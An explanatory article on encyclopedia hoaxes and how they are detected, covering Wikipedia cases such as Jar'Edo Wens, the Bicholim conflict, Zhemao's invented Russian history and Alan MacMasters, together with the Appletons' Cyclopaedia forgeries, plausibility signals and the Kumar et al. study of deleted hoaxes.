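# Encyclopedia Hoax Detection and Machine Plausibility Checks

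## What an encyclopedia hoax is and what a plausibility check must decide

An encyclopedia hoax is a deliberate falsehood that someone writes into a reference work, hoping readers will believe it. Most of what researchers know about these hoaxes comes from Wikipedia, which almost anyone can edit and whose software records who wrote what and when. That record usually remains available after the hoax is removed, so researchers can look for what was odd about the entry before anyone suspected it.

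In January 2023 an editor created an English Wikipedia article on Amberlihisar, a fortress that Mehmed the Conqueror supposedly built at Trabzon, in Turkey, in 1466. The text is preserved at *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Amberlihisar*. It describes an Armenian architect, a legend about a lute-playing princess, a siege in 1536 and a six-month Russian siege in 1877–78, and it cites 22 references in English, Turkish and Russian. The article passed volunteer review of submitted drafts, and nobody established that the fortress was fictional until December 2023, according to WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia editors who look for machine-written text. The technology site TechSpot attributed the article to a chatbot and said it included enough true detail to be credible.

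A reader could have checked the article without any expertise in Ottoman history. One of its references is to an article on the fortress itself, in volume 36 of a Turkish history journal, and a reader could have looked for it. A reader could also have looked for the six-month siege in a history of the 1877–78 war, which would hardly leave it out. The fortress was supposed to be large, on a hill above a city and open to visitors, so a map or a photograph should have shown it. Wikipedia's records would have shown who created the article and whether any other article had ever mentioned the place. Each of these is a plausibility check, an estimate of how likely a claim is to be true, or a thing to exist, that someone makes before or without full verification.

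### Hoaxes, errors and machine inventions

In *Disinformation on the Web*, the largest study of deleted Wikipedia hoaxes, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) distinguish hoax articles from hoax facts. A hoax article is a whole entry about an invented person, thing or event, written to pass as real, such as the entry on "Balboa Creole French", a language supposedly spoken by islanders in California. A hoax fact is a deliberate falsehood in an entry about something real. In August 2026, for example, someone apparently vandalised the Wikipedia page of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to say he had died. Google's automated systems briefly repeated the claim in search results (IBTimes UK, *Google Search Result Falsely Declares Sam Altman Dead After Wikipedia Page Is Vandalised*, 2026).

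The distinction between a hoax article and a hoax fact is less clear when a real person invents a more impressive identity. A Glasgow call-centre worker once wrote an article about himself as a highly decorated army officer. Kumar and colleagues reasonably treat it as a hoax article, because the officer never existed. They leave hoax facts out of their study because Wikipedia editors could flag a whole page as a hoax, which left a record, but had no precise way to mark a single false fact in a mostly correct article.

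A hoax differs from an honest error in its intent to deceive. Researchers use "disinformation" for falsehoods created to deceive and "misinformation" for falsehoods passed on in good faith. Some true material also resembles a hoax. Wikipedia's guideline *Do not create hoaxes* notes that the writer of a wildly implausible article may have been legitimately describing a novel or a game and forgotten to mention that it is fiction.

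Text invented by a language model doesn't fit well under either "hoax" or "error". A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next, and it writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Nothing in this procedure requires the result to be true. LLMpedia's *Anadolu Fortress* is a harmless example, an encyclopedia entry that GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up. It appears under a notice that it may contain inaccuracies or "hallucinations", the usual word for a model's inventions, and nobody is trying to deceive anyone. An invented entry of this kind would be a hoax if someone pasted it into Wikipedia knowing it was baseless, but the same text would be an error if they believed it.

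The motive hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a fortress exists. It matters more to anyone who uses old hoaxes as evidence, because people who mean to deceive, unlike those who are merely wrong, have a reason to hide the evidence and may do so.

### Missing traces and copied ones

A checker looking for a fortress that does not exist can observe only that a search found nothing, but searches also find nothing about real things that are rare, remote or very new. Wikipedia's guideline on hoaxes records cases in which several editors took a subject for a hoax and it "turned out to be true, and merely obscure". Under the guideline, an investigation by one or two people is therefore usually insufficient. Living people face a milder version of the problem. Rowlands (2026) notes in *You Finally Got a Wikipedia Page. Then It Vanished* that editors flag biographies for deletion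 every day because the subjects are not "notable" enough. These people exist but lack the substantial coverage in independent sources that notability roughly requires.

How much a silence is worth depends on how much noise a real thing would have made. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of invention after the search = odds before × P(nothing found, if invented) ÷ P(nothing found, if real)

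In a hypothetical example, a search never finds anything about an invented subject, and would miss a real fortress that had been besieged for six months only once in a hundred times. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds that the fortress is invented by 100. If the subject is a village poet, and the same search would miss half of all real village poets, finding nothing only doubles the odds. The false report of Altman's death was an easy case by this reasoning, because every major news organisation would have covered his death and none had confirmed it.

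The calculation depends on the assumption that a search for something invented finds nothing. That assumption fails with circular sourcing, in which a false claim passes from one source to another until the copies look like independent support. On Wikipedia, this typically starts when someone adds a claim without a source. A journalist repeats it without saying where it came from, and an editor later cites the newspaper story in the Wikipedia article as proof. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. By then, a student's joke name for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", had appeared in several British newspapers.

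Two sources are independent only if neither took the claim from the other and they did not both take it from a third. Ten newspapers that copied one Wikipedia sentence count as one weak source. A checker therefore has to find out where each mention came from and when it appeared, which is much more work than counting search results. A mention that predates the Wikipedia entry cannot have been copied from it, though the hoaxer may have planted that mention.

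### From creation to deletion

English Wikipedia has barred anonymous visitors from creating articles since January 2006, so every hoax article since then was created from an account with a registration date and a list of earlier edits.

The next check is patrol, which began in November 2007. Experienced volunteers work through a feed of new pages and pass or flag each one. Kumar and colleagues found that patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. Under Wikipedia's current patrol instructions, a reviewer looks at any automatic warnings and the page's history, reads the article, spot-checks the sources "where accessible" and then decides. Some sources are hard to check, as a reviewer in another country cannot easily open a Turkish local history from 2007. Pages stay out of external search engines until they pass, so patrol can also stop a hoax from spreading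 beyond Wikipedia.

Kumar and colleagues describe patrollers as trusted, verified editors, but The Signpost (2018), a newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce, reported that patrolling was once open to every registered user, qualified or not. Only authorised reviewers can now mark a page as patrolled, so detection rates from the earlier period may not apply today.

An editor can flag a suspected hoax during patrol or years later by adding a warning template to the page. There is one template for blatant hoaxes and another for doubtful cases. Blatant hoaxes qualify for speedy deletion, in which an administrator removes the page without debate. Wikipedia's criteria allow this only in a short list of situations. Doubtful cases go to a discussion, which now normally runs for a week and ends with the article deleted or the flag removed. Articles that are kept were wrongly flagged, and researchers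 can use them to study what makes true things look false. Kumar and colleagues define a hoax's survival time as the time between patrol and flagging.

Machine-written text has recently complicated the last stage. In August 2025 editors adopted a rule that 404 Media covered in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Administrators may now delete an article without the usual seven-day discussion if, for instance, it still contains a chatbot's remarks to the person who prompted it, as Heise explained in *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. By 2026, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content largely prohibited such text and allowed editors to revert a known AI user's edits without reviewing each one. Newer deletion records are probably worse evidence about hoaxes, because administrators can now delete an article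 for how it was produced before anyone has asked whether its subject is real.

### Four families of signals

Kumar and colleagues group the clues about an article into four types. Appearance signals are what a reader sees on the page, including the article's length, its formatting, and the density of its links and references. Link coherence is the number of links among the articles that the article links to, divided by the number possible. Prior mentions are occurrences of the subject's name in other Wikipedia articles before its own article existed. Creator history is the age of the account that created the article and the edits it had made by then.

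A hoaxer fully controls how an article looks but has less control over everything else. Language models can now produce that look with almost no effort. In an opinion piece on AI-made references, The Signpost (2026) argued that these models have learned what encyclopedia articles look like without learning why they look that way. The Amberlihisar article had section headings, an information box and footnotes with page numbers, but its creator could not as easily have faked a decade of earlier mentions in articles on Trabzon.

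### Machines that check, and how to score them

A language model on its own answers from its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its predictions. They reflect little or nothing that happened after the training cutoff, the date when the training data end. Asked about the fortress of Amberlihisar, a model may describe it or may abstain, declining to describe something it has no knowledge of. Abstaining is safer, but it doesn't show whether the place is fictional, obscure or newer than the cutoff.

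A retrieval pipeline turns the question into a search query, fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. This lets the model use information published after its training cutoff and, in principle, allows the same checks a careful reader would make. However, any copied falsehood in the fetched documents can also end up in the answer.

Evaluating a plausibility checker requires a few standard measures. Suppose a checker examines 100 articles, 10 of which are hoaxes. It flags 12 articles, and 8 of those are hoaxes. The base rate, the share of hoaxes among the articles examined, is 10%.

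| Measure | What it captures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right | 8 ÷ 12 = 67% |
| Recall | Share of hoaxes caught | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% |
| F1 | Precision and recall in one score: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 73% |

Accuracy alone can be misleading here. A detector that never flagged an article would be right about 90 of the 100 articles but would miss all 10 hoaxes.

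Many detectors give each article a score and leave someone else to choose the score at which an article counts as suspicious. Researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve") for these detectors. If each of the 10 hoaxes is paired with each of the 90 genuine articles, the AUC is the share of the 900 pairs in which the hoax has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Precision falls as hoaxes become rarer, but rarity by itself does not change the AUC, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when nearly every article it examines is genuine.

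### Judging plausibility and verifying

Verifying a claim means tracing it to a source that was in a position to know and confirming that the source supports it. A plausibility check stops earlier and estimates only how suspicious the claim is. The Signpost piece on AI-made references gives an example. PubMed, a database of medical papers, numbers its records upwards from 1. The writer collected the titles of the first thousand, searched Wikipedia for articles that contained them, and used the language model Claude to exclude every article to which the paper might plausibly be relevant, which left hundreds. A mismatch of this kind is a good reason to inspect an article, but it does not show that any particular sentence in the article is false.

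Failure to verify a claim does not refute it. Wikipedia places the burden of proof on the author of a challenged article, and editors must remove whatever nobody can support. This rule is reasonable for a publisher but is a poor test of whether something exists. A machine that treated "no source found" as "invented" would repeat the mistake that editors have made with obscure but real subjects.

Studies of how well people and machines make these estimates draw on very different samples. Case records favour successful hoaxes, because Wikipedia's editors count a hoax as notable only if it lasted more than a month or attracted media coverage. Platform-wide data also include crude failures. For example, Kumar and colleagues used 21,218 articles that editors had flagged and deleted. But such data are observational, so they don't show whether a hoax lasted for years because it was skilful or because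 a patroller was careless. The researchers therefore added an experiment in which every rater saw articles under the same conditions and could not search the web.

The choice of genuine articles for comparison matters as much as the choice of hoaxes. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) compares hoaxes from a public list, all of which editors discovered outside patrol, with legitimate articles that users created on the same day. This controls for changes in Wikipedia's practices over time but not for differences in subject. *Hoaxpedia* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) matches 311 hoaxes with genuine articles of similar meaning, so that a classifier reading the text could not succeed just by recognising the topic.

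Experimenters who invent names and ask language models about them, or who plant a fabrication in public and wait, know from the start what is false. But their inventions may be cruder or subtler than what real hoaxers write, and a few planted cases give little evidence of how often a system fails. Samples of exposed hoaxes contain real hoaxers' work, but only what somebody caught. According to Wikipedia's guideline on hoaxes, many others probably remain undiscovered.

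## Case records: how fabricated entries were exposed

Some invented entries stay in print for more than a century. *Appletons' Cyclopaedia and a Mysterious Literary Hoax* (Jackson Williams, 2021) singles out the biography of Rudolf Ingulf von Köln, a fictitious German sculptor and explorer who supposedly found gold in California and carved a bust of Columbus. The entry had stood since the 1880s in *Appletons' Cyclopædia of American Biography*. Readers accepted the six-volume work, which contains more than 20,000 biographies, as authoritative for decades.

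### Invented lives in Appletons' Cyclopædia

Contributors to *Appleton's Cyclopedia of American Biography* could easily invent entries and profit slightly from them, because they could suggest new subjects and the publisher paid them by length. The articles were unsigned, and according to the Museum of Hoaxes, the editors generally checked them only for form.

John Hendley Barnhart, bibliographer of the New York Botanical Garden, noticed something wrong by 1909, while he was compiling a card index of botanists. In 1919 he reprinted fourteen of the biographies with his comments. The fourteen men had supposedly published 69 works in 125 volumes, and Barnhart wrote that none of these was in any of the world's great libraries. (He allowed an exception in his notes. The books credited to one Giuseppe Igolino were real, but another botanist from Florence had written them.)

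He also compared the biographies with the history of botany. Gustav Kehr had supposedly published a book on sex in plants in 1631, but the earliest work on that subject dates from 1694. Friedrich Nascher, who knew the American tropics, had supposedly written about the breadfruit tree in 1758, 35 years before anyone brought it there. Jacques du Vivier, born in 1720, had supposedly been secretary to a 1736 expedition to South America.

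Contradictions like these are better evidence than an empty search, which can miss a real but obscure botanist. No real botanist could have written about plants in terms that nobody had yet coined. The remaining innocent explanation is a misprint, which is unlikely when one short entry contains several impossible dates. The Museum of Hoaxes gives a more extreme example, a Spanish geographer whose map showed both American continents sixteen years before Columbus sailed.

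Last, Barnhart observed that the biographies resembled one another. The typical subject was a European who traveled through Latin America, made a large collection, went home and published many scholarly books. One such life was unremarkable, and the repetition was hard to see while the entries were scattered through six volumes. It became obvious once Barnhart printed them together.

Other investigators followed, and by 1935 the count had reached 51, including four botanists whom Barnhart had suspected but had not been ready to condemn. Cantillon, a Jesuit, made the most systematic search in *Some Phantom Jesuits* (1938). He found the index too incomplete to use, so he went through every article from the first volume onward, looking for members of his order. He judged 44 of the Jesuit entries to be forgeries and 156 to be genuine.

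By one count, 22% of the Jesuit biographies in the *Cyclopædia* were false, while the 146 inventions now known make up less than 1% of all its entries. The same oddity is therefore far more suspicious in the biography of a Jesuit missionary than in that of an Ohio senator.

Cantillon examined Nicholas Piet Hermstaedt, supposedly a Dutch missionary, in particular detail. According to the entry, he went to Brazil in 1545, four years before the first Jesuits arrived, and marched in 1558 against a French force that the governor attacked in 1560. His nickname, "the flying father", belonged to a real Jesuit, Leonardo Nunes. Cantillon searched eight bibliographies and library catalogues for Hermstaedt's writings and found none, although one of their titles was almost identical to the title of a real grammar by another Jesuit.

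Another forged entry, on Antoine Horne, closely copied the life of the real António Vieira. It gave Horne the same birth and death years, 1608 and 1697. Like Vieira, Horne supposedly spent much of his life opposing the enslavement of Indians in northern Brazil and went to prison several times. Cantillon observed that if Horne had existed, he should have filled the standard histories as Vieira does. The argument from missing traces is strongest here, because the historians who would have had to overlook Horne wrote at length about another man doing the same work in the same place.

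Because he lacked time and books, Cantillon then relied on one reference work for most of the remaining entries, Sommervogel's bibliography of Jesuit writers. If it did not list a man's books, he treated the man as invented. This was reasonable for supposedly prolific Jesuit authors, but it produced at least one false alarm. Cantillon dismissed José de Santa Teresa, whom the *Cyclopædia* credited with a history of the wars between Portugal and Holland in Brazil, printed at Rome in 1698. The book exists, but the *Cyclopædia* gave the wrong religious order for its author. He was a Carmelite friar, so he would not appear in a bibliography of Jesuits.

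Later researchers showed that Barnhart's four suspects were also a mixture of two inventions and two real but little-known botanists. They did not expose one of the inventions until 2025.

Mistakes and borderline cases may help explain why the published totals disagree. Cantillon's running total was 96 in January 1938, including Rafael Ferrer, a real missionary for whom the forger invented adventures. Dobson (1993), in *The Spurious Articles In "Appleton's Cyclopaedia of American Biography"*, counted 84 earlier discoveries and added four. The Museum of Hoaxes refers to more than 200 suspicious entries, a looser category than proven ones.

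Nobody knows for certain who wrote the false biographies. Jackson Williams notes that others have suspected two named contributors, William Charles Tenner and Hermann Ritter, and considers the motive unexplained. The position of the forgeries is a clue. Cantillon found no false Jesuits in the first volume, one in the second and all the others in the last four. Ritter is listed as the contributor of articles on South and Central Americans from the third volume onwards. This doesn't prove that he wrote the forgeries, but a checker could have used the contributor list, the nearest thing a printed encyclopedia has to creator history, to decide which volumes to search first.

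Even after the fabrications were exposed, the Gale Research Company reprinted the work in 1968 without removing the known inventions or warning readers about them. By then the *Catholic Encyclopedia* had copied the account of Ferrer almost word for word, as Cantillon was disappointed to find. Anyone who compared the two works would have seen apparently independent agreement.

### Jokes and traps planted by insiders

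The 1980 edition of *The New Grove Dictionary of Music and Musicians*, the standard reference work on music in English, included two composers who never lived. Dag Henrik Esrum-Hellerup was supposedly a nineteenth-century Danish flautist and conductor. His surname combines the names of a Danish village and a Copenhagen suburb. The other, Guglielmo Baldini, was an old joke among musicologists, made up by the German scholar Hugo Riemann nearly a century earlier.

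Both joke entries were exposed soon after publication, and the publisher dropped them from later printings. Checking the contributors would not have helped, because the dictionary's writers were specialists whom the editors had chosen. A search for earlier mentions might even have made Baldini seem more credible. Readers who knew Danish place names or had heard the joke were the best protection.

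Publishers also plant false entries deliberately, as traps for competitors who copy. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* had a biography of Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, a fountain designer turned photographer who was known for pictures of rural American mailboxes and died in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. The 2001 *New Oxford American Dictionary* contained the word "esquivalience", defined as the wilful avoidance of one's official responsibilities. The editors knew from the start that these entries were false, so how long the entries lasted is weak evidence of how hard they were to detect.

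In 2005 Henry Alford described in *The New Yorker* the search for "esquivalience", a false dictionary entry. The searcher knew that the false word began with "e", a letter with about 3,100 entries. Removing familiar words and those in another large dictionary left 360. Checking these against further reference works left six, and a panel of lexicographers mainly suspected "esquivalience".

The other five were genuine, so absence from the usual reference works was a correct sign of a fake in only one case out of six, even after a careful search. The last step also required people who knew how English words are formed. The searcher had a tip that there was a false entry and which letter it began with, information that someone checking an encyclopedia does not ordinarily have.

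### Jar'Edo Wens and the Bicholim conflict

On 29 May 2005, someone without an account, at an Australian internet address, created a Wikipedia article about Jar'Edo Wens, a supposed Aboriginal god of "earthly knowledge and physical might". The article was two sentences long and had no sources. Its creator was active for eleven minutes and made one other contribution, adding a god called "Yohrmum" to a list of Australian deities.

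The same person invented Yohrmum and Jar'Edo Wens, but other editors removed Yohrmum much sooner. Jar'Edo Wens lasted nine years, nine months and three days. It had its own page, which fewer people were likely to come across than the general article on Aboriginal mythology that listed Yohrmum, though luck may also have contributed to the difference.

In August 2009 an editor put a warning on the article saying it had no sources, but nobody marked it as a possible hoax for more than five years. The warning was accurate but not very informative, since tens of thousands of Wikipedia articles more than ten years old still lack sources, and most of them are probably about real things. Checking the author's other edit would have taken a minute and revealed much more.

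When editors finally discussed the article, they focused on the name. The Journal, an Irish news site, quoted one editor who found it inconsistent with "naming and linguistic conventions in Australia" and another who suggested it was "Jared Owens" with the spacing and punctuation changed. The second explanation seems obvious once someone has pointed it out, so it is weak evidence that readers would generally notice an odd name. Testing whether they would requires a controlled experiment.

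In the meantime, editors translated the article into French, Polish, Russian and Turkish, and a 2012 book on atheism included the god among 500 that people no longer worship. Kumar and colleagues add that he inspired the name of a character in a science fiction book. By 2014 a web search would have found him in several languages and in print, but all of these mentions probably came from the same two sentences.

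Wikipedia's article on the Bicholim conflict, created in July 2007, described a war between the Portuguese rulers of Goa and the Maratha Empire in 1640 and 1641, at length and with citations to books. A reviewer soon awarded it "good article" status, which Wikipedia gives to articles that meet standards for writing, coverage and sourcing. Kumar and colleagues report that it kept that status for five years.

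Late in 2012, an editor who used the name ShelfSkewed tried to trace the books the article cited and found no sign that the main ones existed. A reader who knew Indian history could also have detected the hoax from the text alone. Shivaji, the founder of the Maratha state, was about ten years old in 1640 and was not crowned until 1674. A Maratha empire at war with Portugal in 1640 is therefore an anachronism, like Kehr's book on sex in plants.

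The review of the Bicholim conflict article probably made matters worse. A reviewer can judge prose, structure and the presence of footnotes without opening any of the cited books, but later readers had reason to assume that someone had already checked the article. People trusted it because it looked credible, whereas the Jar'Edo Wens entry looked suspicious and nobody acted on that.

### Zhemao's invented Russia

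Between 2012 and 2022, a Chinese-language Wikipedia editor known as Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on invented events in Russian history, mostly medieval. Many were about a great silver mine at Kashin and the rivalry between the princes of Tver and the dukes of Moscow. Kashin and Tver are real towns, but Zhemao invented the mine and many of the battles and people around it. The longest article was nearly the length of a novel. It described three invented Tatar uprisings and included a map she had drawn herself.

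She said she had a doctorate from Moscow State University and a Russian husband. She also ran at least four other accounts, posing on one as a doctoral student at Peking University, and used them to support her edits. Early in 2022 a veteran editor gave her an award for her work. Another of her articles, on the Soviet deportations of Chinese people, became a "featured article", a higher rank than "good article". Editors translated it into English, Arabic and Russian.

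Checking the creator's history would have cleared her, because for most of the decade each new hoax came from an established account whose owner other editors respected. An account's age also doesn't show that the same person has always used it. One of her additional accounts had a history going back to 2010, but she gained control of it only in 2019. The check works against people who join, write a hoax and leave, but it is much weaker against someone willing to stay.

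Prior mentions and link coherence have a similar weakness. Zhemao later explained that she wrote new articles to fill gaps in her earlier inventions, so she could have mentioned a subject in several existing articles before she gave it its own.

Fabricated articles that link to one another can greatly raise link coherence. A hypothetical article that links to ten others has 45 possible pairs among them. If five of the ten are inventions by the same author and all link to one another, they contribute 10 connected pairs. That gives a link coherence of 22% even if none of the real articles is connected to anything else on the list. A lone hoax article that links to ten unrelated real articles would score close to zero.

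A checker could discount mentions and links added by the author of the article it is checking. This rule would have exposed much of Zhemao's network as her own work, although her additional accounts would have hidden some of it. It would also penalise honest specialists, who often write most of Wikipedia's coverage of a small subject.

Yifan, a Chinese novelist, found her out after he came across the Kashin mine entry while researching a book and became interested in its details of soil and refining methods. He noticed that the equivalent Russian articles were much shorter or did not exist, although a large medieval silver mine in Russia should have left more traces in Russian than in Chinese. He then checked the references. One cited for a passage on medieval mining led to an article on modern automated mining. Russian speakers he asked for help found that some of the cited pages or editions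 did not exist.

Yifan published his findings in June 2022. Zhemao apologised the same month and said that she was a housewife with no advanced degree and could not read Russian fluently. She had put Russian texts through translation software and made up whatever she could not understand. Editors checked that articles cited respectable sources and did not plagiarise them, but they generally assumed that obscure books in Russian supported her claims. One of her references was to a nonexistent Chinese translation of a famous 29-volume history of Russia, so a checker who confirmed only the author and title would have missed the fabrication.

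### Alan MacMasters and the toaster

On 6 February 2012, Alan MacMasters, an engineering student at the University of Surrey, was in a lecture where the class heard a warning against relying on Wikipedia. The lecturer mentioned that a friend had edited the article on toasters to name herself as the inventor. Afterwards, MacMasters's friend Alex replaced her name with MacMasters's and falsely added that he had invented the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893.

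A year later Alex created a biography of MacMasters, the supposed Victorian inventor, with a photograph of himself edited to look old. Input, a technology magazine, noted that the article seemed relatively plausible and included dates of birth and death, a place at the University of Edinburgh and a handful of citations. Unlike "Jar'Edo Wens", the name gave no hint of a hoax, since it was an ordinary Scottish name that may have belonged to a real Scot.

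Newspapers including *The Scotsman* and the *Daily Mirror* repeated the story, as did museums and several books. When the Bank of England asked the public whom to put on a new £50 note, MacMasters was among the 989 eligible names. Alex and other editors cited some of the published accounts in the Wikipedia article where the story began, and after a few years the fabricated biography had better references than many true ones.

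Checking when mentions of MacMasters first appeared would have helped more than counting sources. A checker looking for prior mentions would have found him in the toaster article a year before he had an article of his own, and would have treated this as supporting evidence unless they also looked at who had added the name. A search for mentions from before February 2012 should have found nothing about him, which would be improbable for someone who had supposedly produced a well-known household appliance in a city with newspapers, a university and easy access to patents.

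In July 2022 a teenage student in Kent heard about MacMasters from a teacher, looked him up and saw that his photograph was a modern fake. The student posted this on Reddit without realising that MacMasters was also fictional. A reader raised the post on Wikipediocracy, a forum for critics of Wikipedia, and people there established that the biography was a hoax. It had lasted more than nine years. Alex later claimed that other editors had added many of the details and that plenty of people had known the truth all along. If they had, the hoax lasted partly because they kept quiet.

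### Wikipedia's list of hoaxes

Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of hoaxes, and most popular accounts of the subject draw on it. The Signpost (2013) counted 198 entries in January of that year, about one for every hundred deleted hoaxes that Kumar and colleagues later studied. The two collections cover somewhat different periods, but the list would still be a small fraction of the deleted hoaxes in a more exact comparison.

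The list includes only hoaxes that survived for at least a month or received media coverage, so it leaves out nearly everything that patrollers catch on the first day. Because it records the cases where checking new articles failed, it can make checking look less effective than it is.

Wikipedia's record for the longest-surviving hoax has risen steadily. In July 2014 it belonged to a two-sentence biography of a supposed Roman, Gaius Flavius Antoninus, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2014). In 2015 Jar'Edo Wens took the record from "Pikes on Cliffs", which had lasted nine years and eight and a half months. Later that year an editor exposed Jack Robichaux, a supposed criminal from nineteenth-century New Orleans, after more than ten years. According to The Signpost, editors found two older hoaxes in August 2020: *The Gates of Saturn*, a television show that never existed, and Mustelodon,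 an invented fossil mammal whose entry had lasted 14 years and 9 months.

An article about Jacob Isaacson, an American composer who supposedly invented a colour-based notation system, outlasted them all. It was more than seventeen and a half years old when an editor nominated it for deletion in February 2026. Survival times like these reflect Wikipedia's age as much as the skill of hoaxers, because the site began in 2001 and could not have contained a seventeen-year-old hoax in 2015.

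Robichaux and Isaacson also show how a weak signal can start a useful check. In 2013 an editor marked the Robichaux article as an "orphan", meaning that no other article linked to it. That eventually brought it to the attention of a volunteer who looks for hoaxes. Business Insider's *Wikipedia's longest hoax ever gets busted after more than 10 years* quotes the volunteer's verdict that the case was "not found in book cited". Plenty of genuine articles are orphans, so the missing links justified only a closer look, and checking the book settled the matter.

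The editor searched for the composer Isaacson and found a single mention, in the programme of a film festival held in July 2008, a month after the article appeared. The programme named two performers who were going to play his last work. The article's creator had edited only one other page, about the band Pram, whose members included one of the performers, Matt Eaton. The creator's edit history therefore gave the editor someone to ask as well as a reason for suspicion. The editor wrote to the band, and Eaton replied within an hour that he had invented Isaacson for the performance.

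The signals in recorded cases may mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose hoaxers write 100 articles, half with no references and half with convincing false ones. Editors catch 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 40 articles without references and 10 with them. Anyone who studied these 50 known hoaxes would find that 80% had no references, although the true share was 50%. They might then recommend looking for articles without references, but 40 of the 50 hoaxes still online would have them. This bias will arise wherever people find hoaxes using the same signals that researchers then measure.

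Some hoaxes come to light without any check. The Signpost reported in 2014 that the journalist EJ Dickson and a friend had added a false statement about the children's book character Amelia Bedelia to Wikipedia five years earlier as a joke. Editors removed it only after Dickson saw other writers repeating it on Twitter and confessed in an article. A checker has less to go on when a false fact sits in an otherwise accurate entry, because there is no suspicious new page or unfamiliar subject.

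Kumar and colleagues describe the famous examples as cherry-picked, but a fuller sample is hard to get because Wikipedia has permanently removed most deleted hoaxes from public view. Kumar and colleagues read them under a non-disclosure agreement. The project's data page, Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes*, offers other researchers only a smaller set that had survived on public websites.

Case records also lack a comparison group. They show that Jar'Edo Wens had no sources and that Zhemao's articles had many, but not how often either is true of genuine articles from the same year. Without those rates, nobody can say how much a signal should change a checker's mind. One well-documented case is still enough to show that a particular signal can fail.

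### Signals and exposure in the seven cases

In most of the seven cases, the person who exposed the fabrication either knew the field or tried to follow a reference. Barnhart knew the literature of American botany, Cantillon knew the history of his order, and ShelfSkewed and Yifan looked for cited works. MacMasters is the clearest exception, since his exposure began with a doctored photograph. The entry creator's history did not raise the first suspicion in any of the cases, although it was strong evidence against Jar'Edo Wens from the first day.

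In the table, "warning" means the signal suggested that the entry was invented, and "reassuring" means it suggested that the entry was genuine. A dash means the signal does not apply or the case provides too little evidence to judge.

| Case | Creator | Mentions and links elsewhere | Name and text | References | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appletons' *Cyclopædia*, from 1887 | Warning in hindsight: forgeries cluster in later volumes | Warning: absent from specialist histories | Warning to experts: impossible dates | Warning: books in no major library | A botanist, then librarians and historians |
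| *New Grove* composers, 1980 | Reassuring: chosen specialists | Mixed: Baldini was an older joke | Warning to readers who knew Danish place names | – | The joke came out soon after publication |
| Mountweazel, 1975, and "esquivalience", 2001 | Reassuring: the publishers' own staff | Warning for "esquivalience", but also for five real words | Warning: comic details, odd word formation | – | Makers knew; a search found "esquivalience" after a tip |
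| Jar'Edo Wens, 2005–2015 | Warning: anonymous, active for eleven minutes | Reassuring later: copies in books and other languages | Warning: two sentences, English name in disguise | Warning: none | Editors who questioned the name |
| Bicholim conflict, 2007–2012 | – | – | Reassuring in form; warning in its dates | Warning once someone looked for the books | An editor who tried to trace the sources |
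| Zhemao, 2012–2022 | Reassuring: respected, long-standing editor | Reassuring within her network; warning in Russian | Reassuring: long and detailed | Warning once someone opened them | A novelist who followed the references |
| Alan MacMasters, 2012–2022 | – | Reassuring, but planted or copied | Reassuring text; doctored photograph | Reassuring, but circular | A student who doubted the photograph, then a forum |

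## What the record of 21,218 deleted hoaxes shows

Kumar and colleagues could compare deleted hoaxes with genuine articles from the same days, whereas case records have no comparison group. Their 21,218 hoaxes were all the English Wikipedia articles that had been patrolled, then flagged and deleted as hoaxes.

An article counts as a hoax in this dataset if editors judged it to be one, so the count includes any true articles they deleted by mistake. Editors deleted 88% of the articles they judged to be hoaxes within a day of flagging, which is not long enough to order an obscure book from a library. They cleared another 960 articles, about 4% of all those flagged. The real rate of false alarms is probably somewhat higher, because that 4% leaves out mistaken deletions.

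### How long hoaxes lasted

Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

About 1,700 of the hoaxes, or 8%, survived the first day. Half of these lasted at least another month, and 18% lasted at least another year. A hoax's chances of surviving improved the longer it lasted.

This pattern can arise simply because editors catch the crude hoaxes first. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 hoaxes are crude, with a 90% chance of exposure on any given day, and that the other 100 are skilful, with a 1% chance. Editors then catch 81% of the hoaxes on the first day, 43% of the remainder on the second and 8% of the rest on the third. The rate falls because most of the crude hoaxes have gone, even though no individual hoax has become harder to catch. Attention probably falls as well, since a patroller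 looks at each new page once and nobody has to look again. The survival figures are not enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

The percentages cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually caught, so they understate the share that last a long time. If another 1,000 undetected hoaxes had already been online for over a year, the share lasting more than a year would be between 5% and 6%.

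Patrol also looks less thorough by another count in the same paper. Kumar and colleagues identified 12,901 hoaxes that patrollers flagged and 2,692 that patrollers let through, a miss rate of about 17%. These two groups don't account for all 21,218 hoaxes. Patrol may also have slowed since then, as Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke described the process in 2024 as always in backlog.

### How many people read them

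Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote that the worst hoaxes last a long time, get significant traffic and are used as sources by credible news media. Kumar and colleagues used these criteria to measure harm. To study traffic, they looked at the 1,175 hoaxes that survived for at least a week and excluded the days around patrol and flagging, when many visitors would have been editors.

The median surviving hoax in this group had 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for genuine articles that users had created on the same days. Only 1% of the hoaxes averaged 100 or more views a day, but 375 received more than 1,000 views in total before they were exposed, and 24 received more than 10,000.

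The hoaxes that lasted longest also had the most views in total, and Kumar and colleagues found the same trend after subtracting various constant amounts of automated traffic. They therefore rejected the idea that every view carries the same small risk of exposure. If it did, popular hoaxes would disappear quickly and obscure ones slowly, but both would collect about the same total number of views on average.

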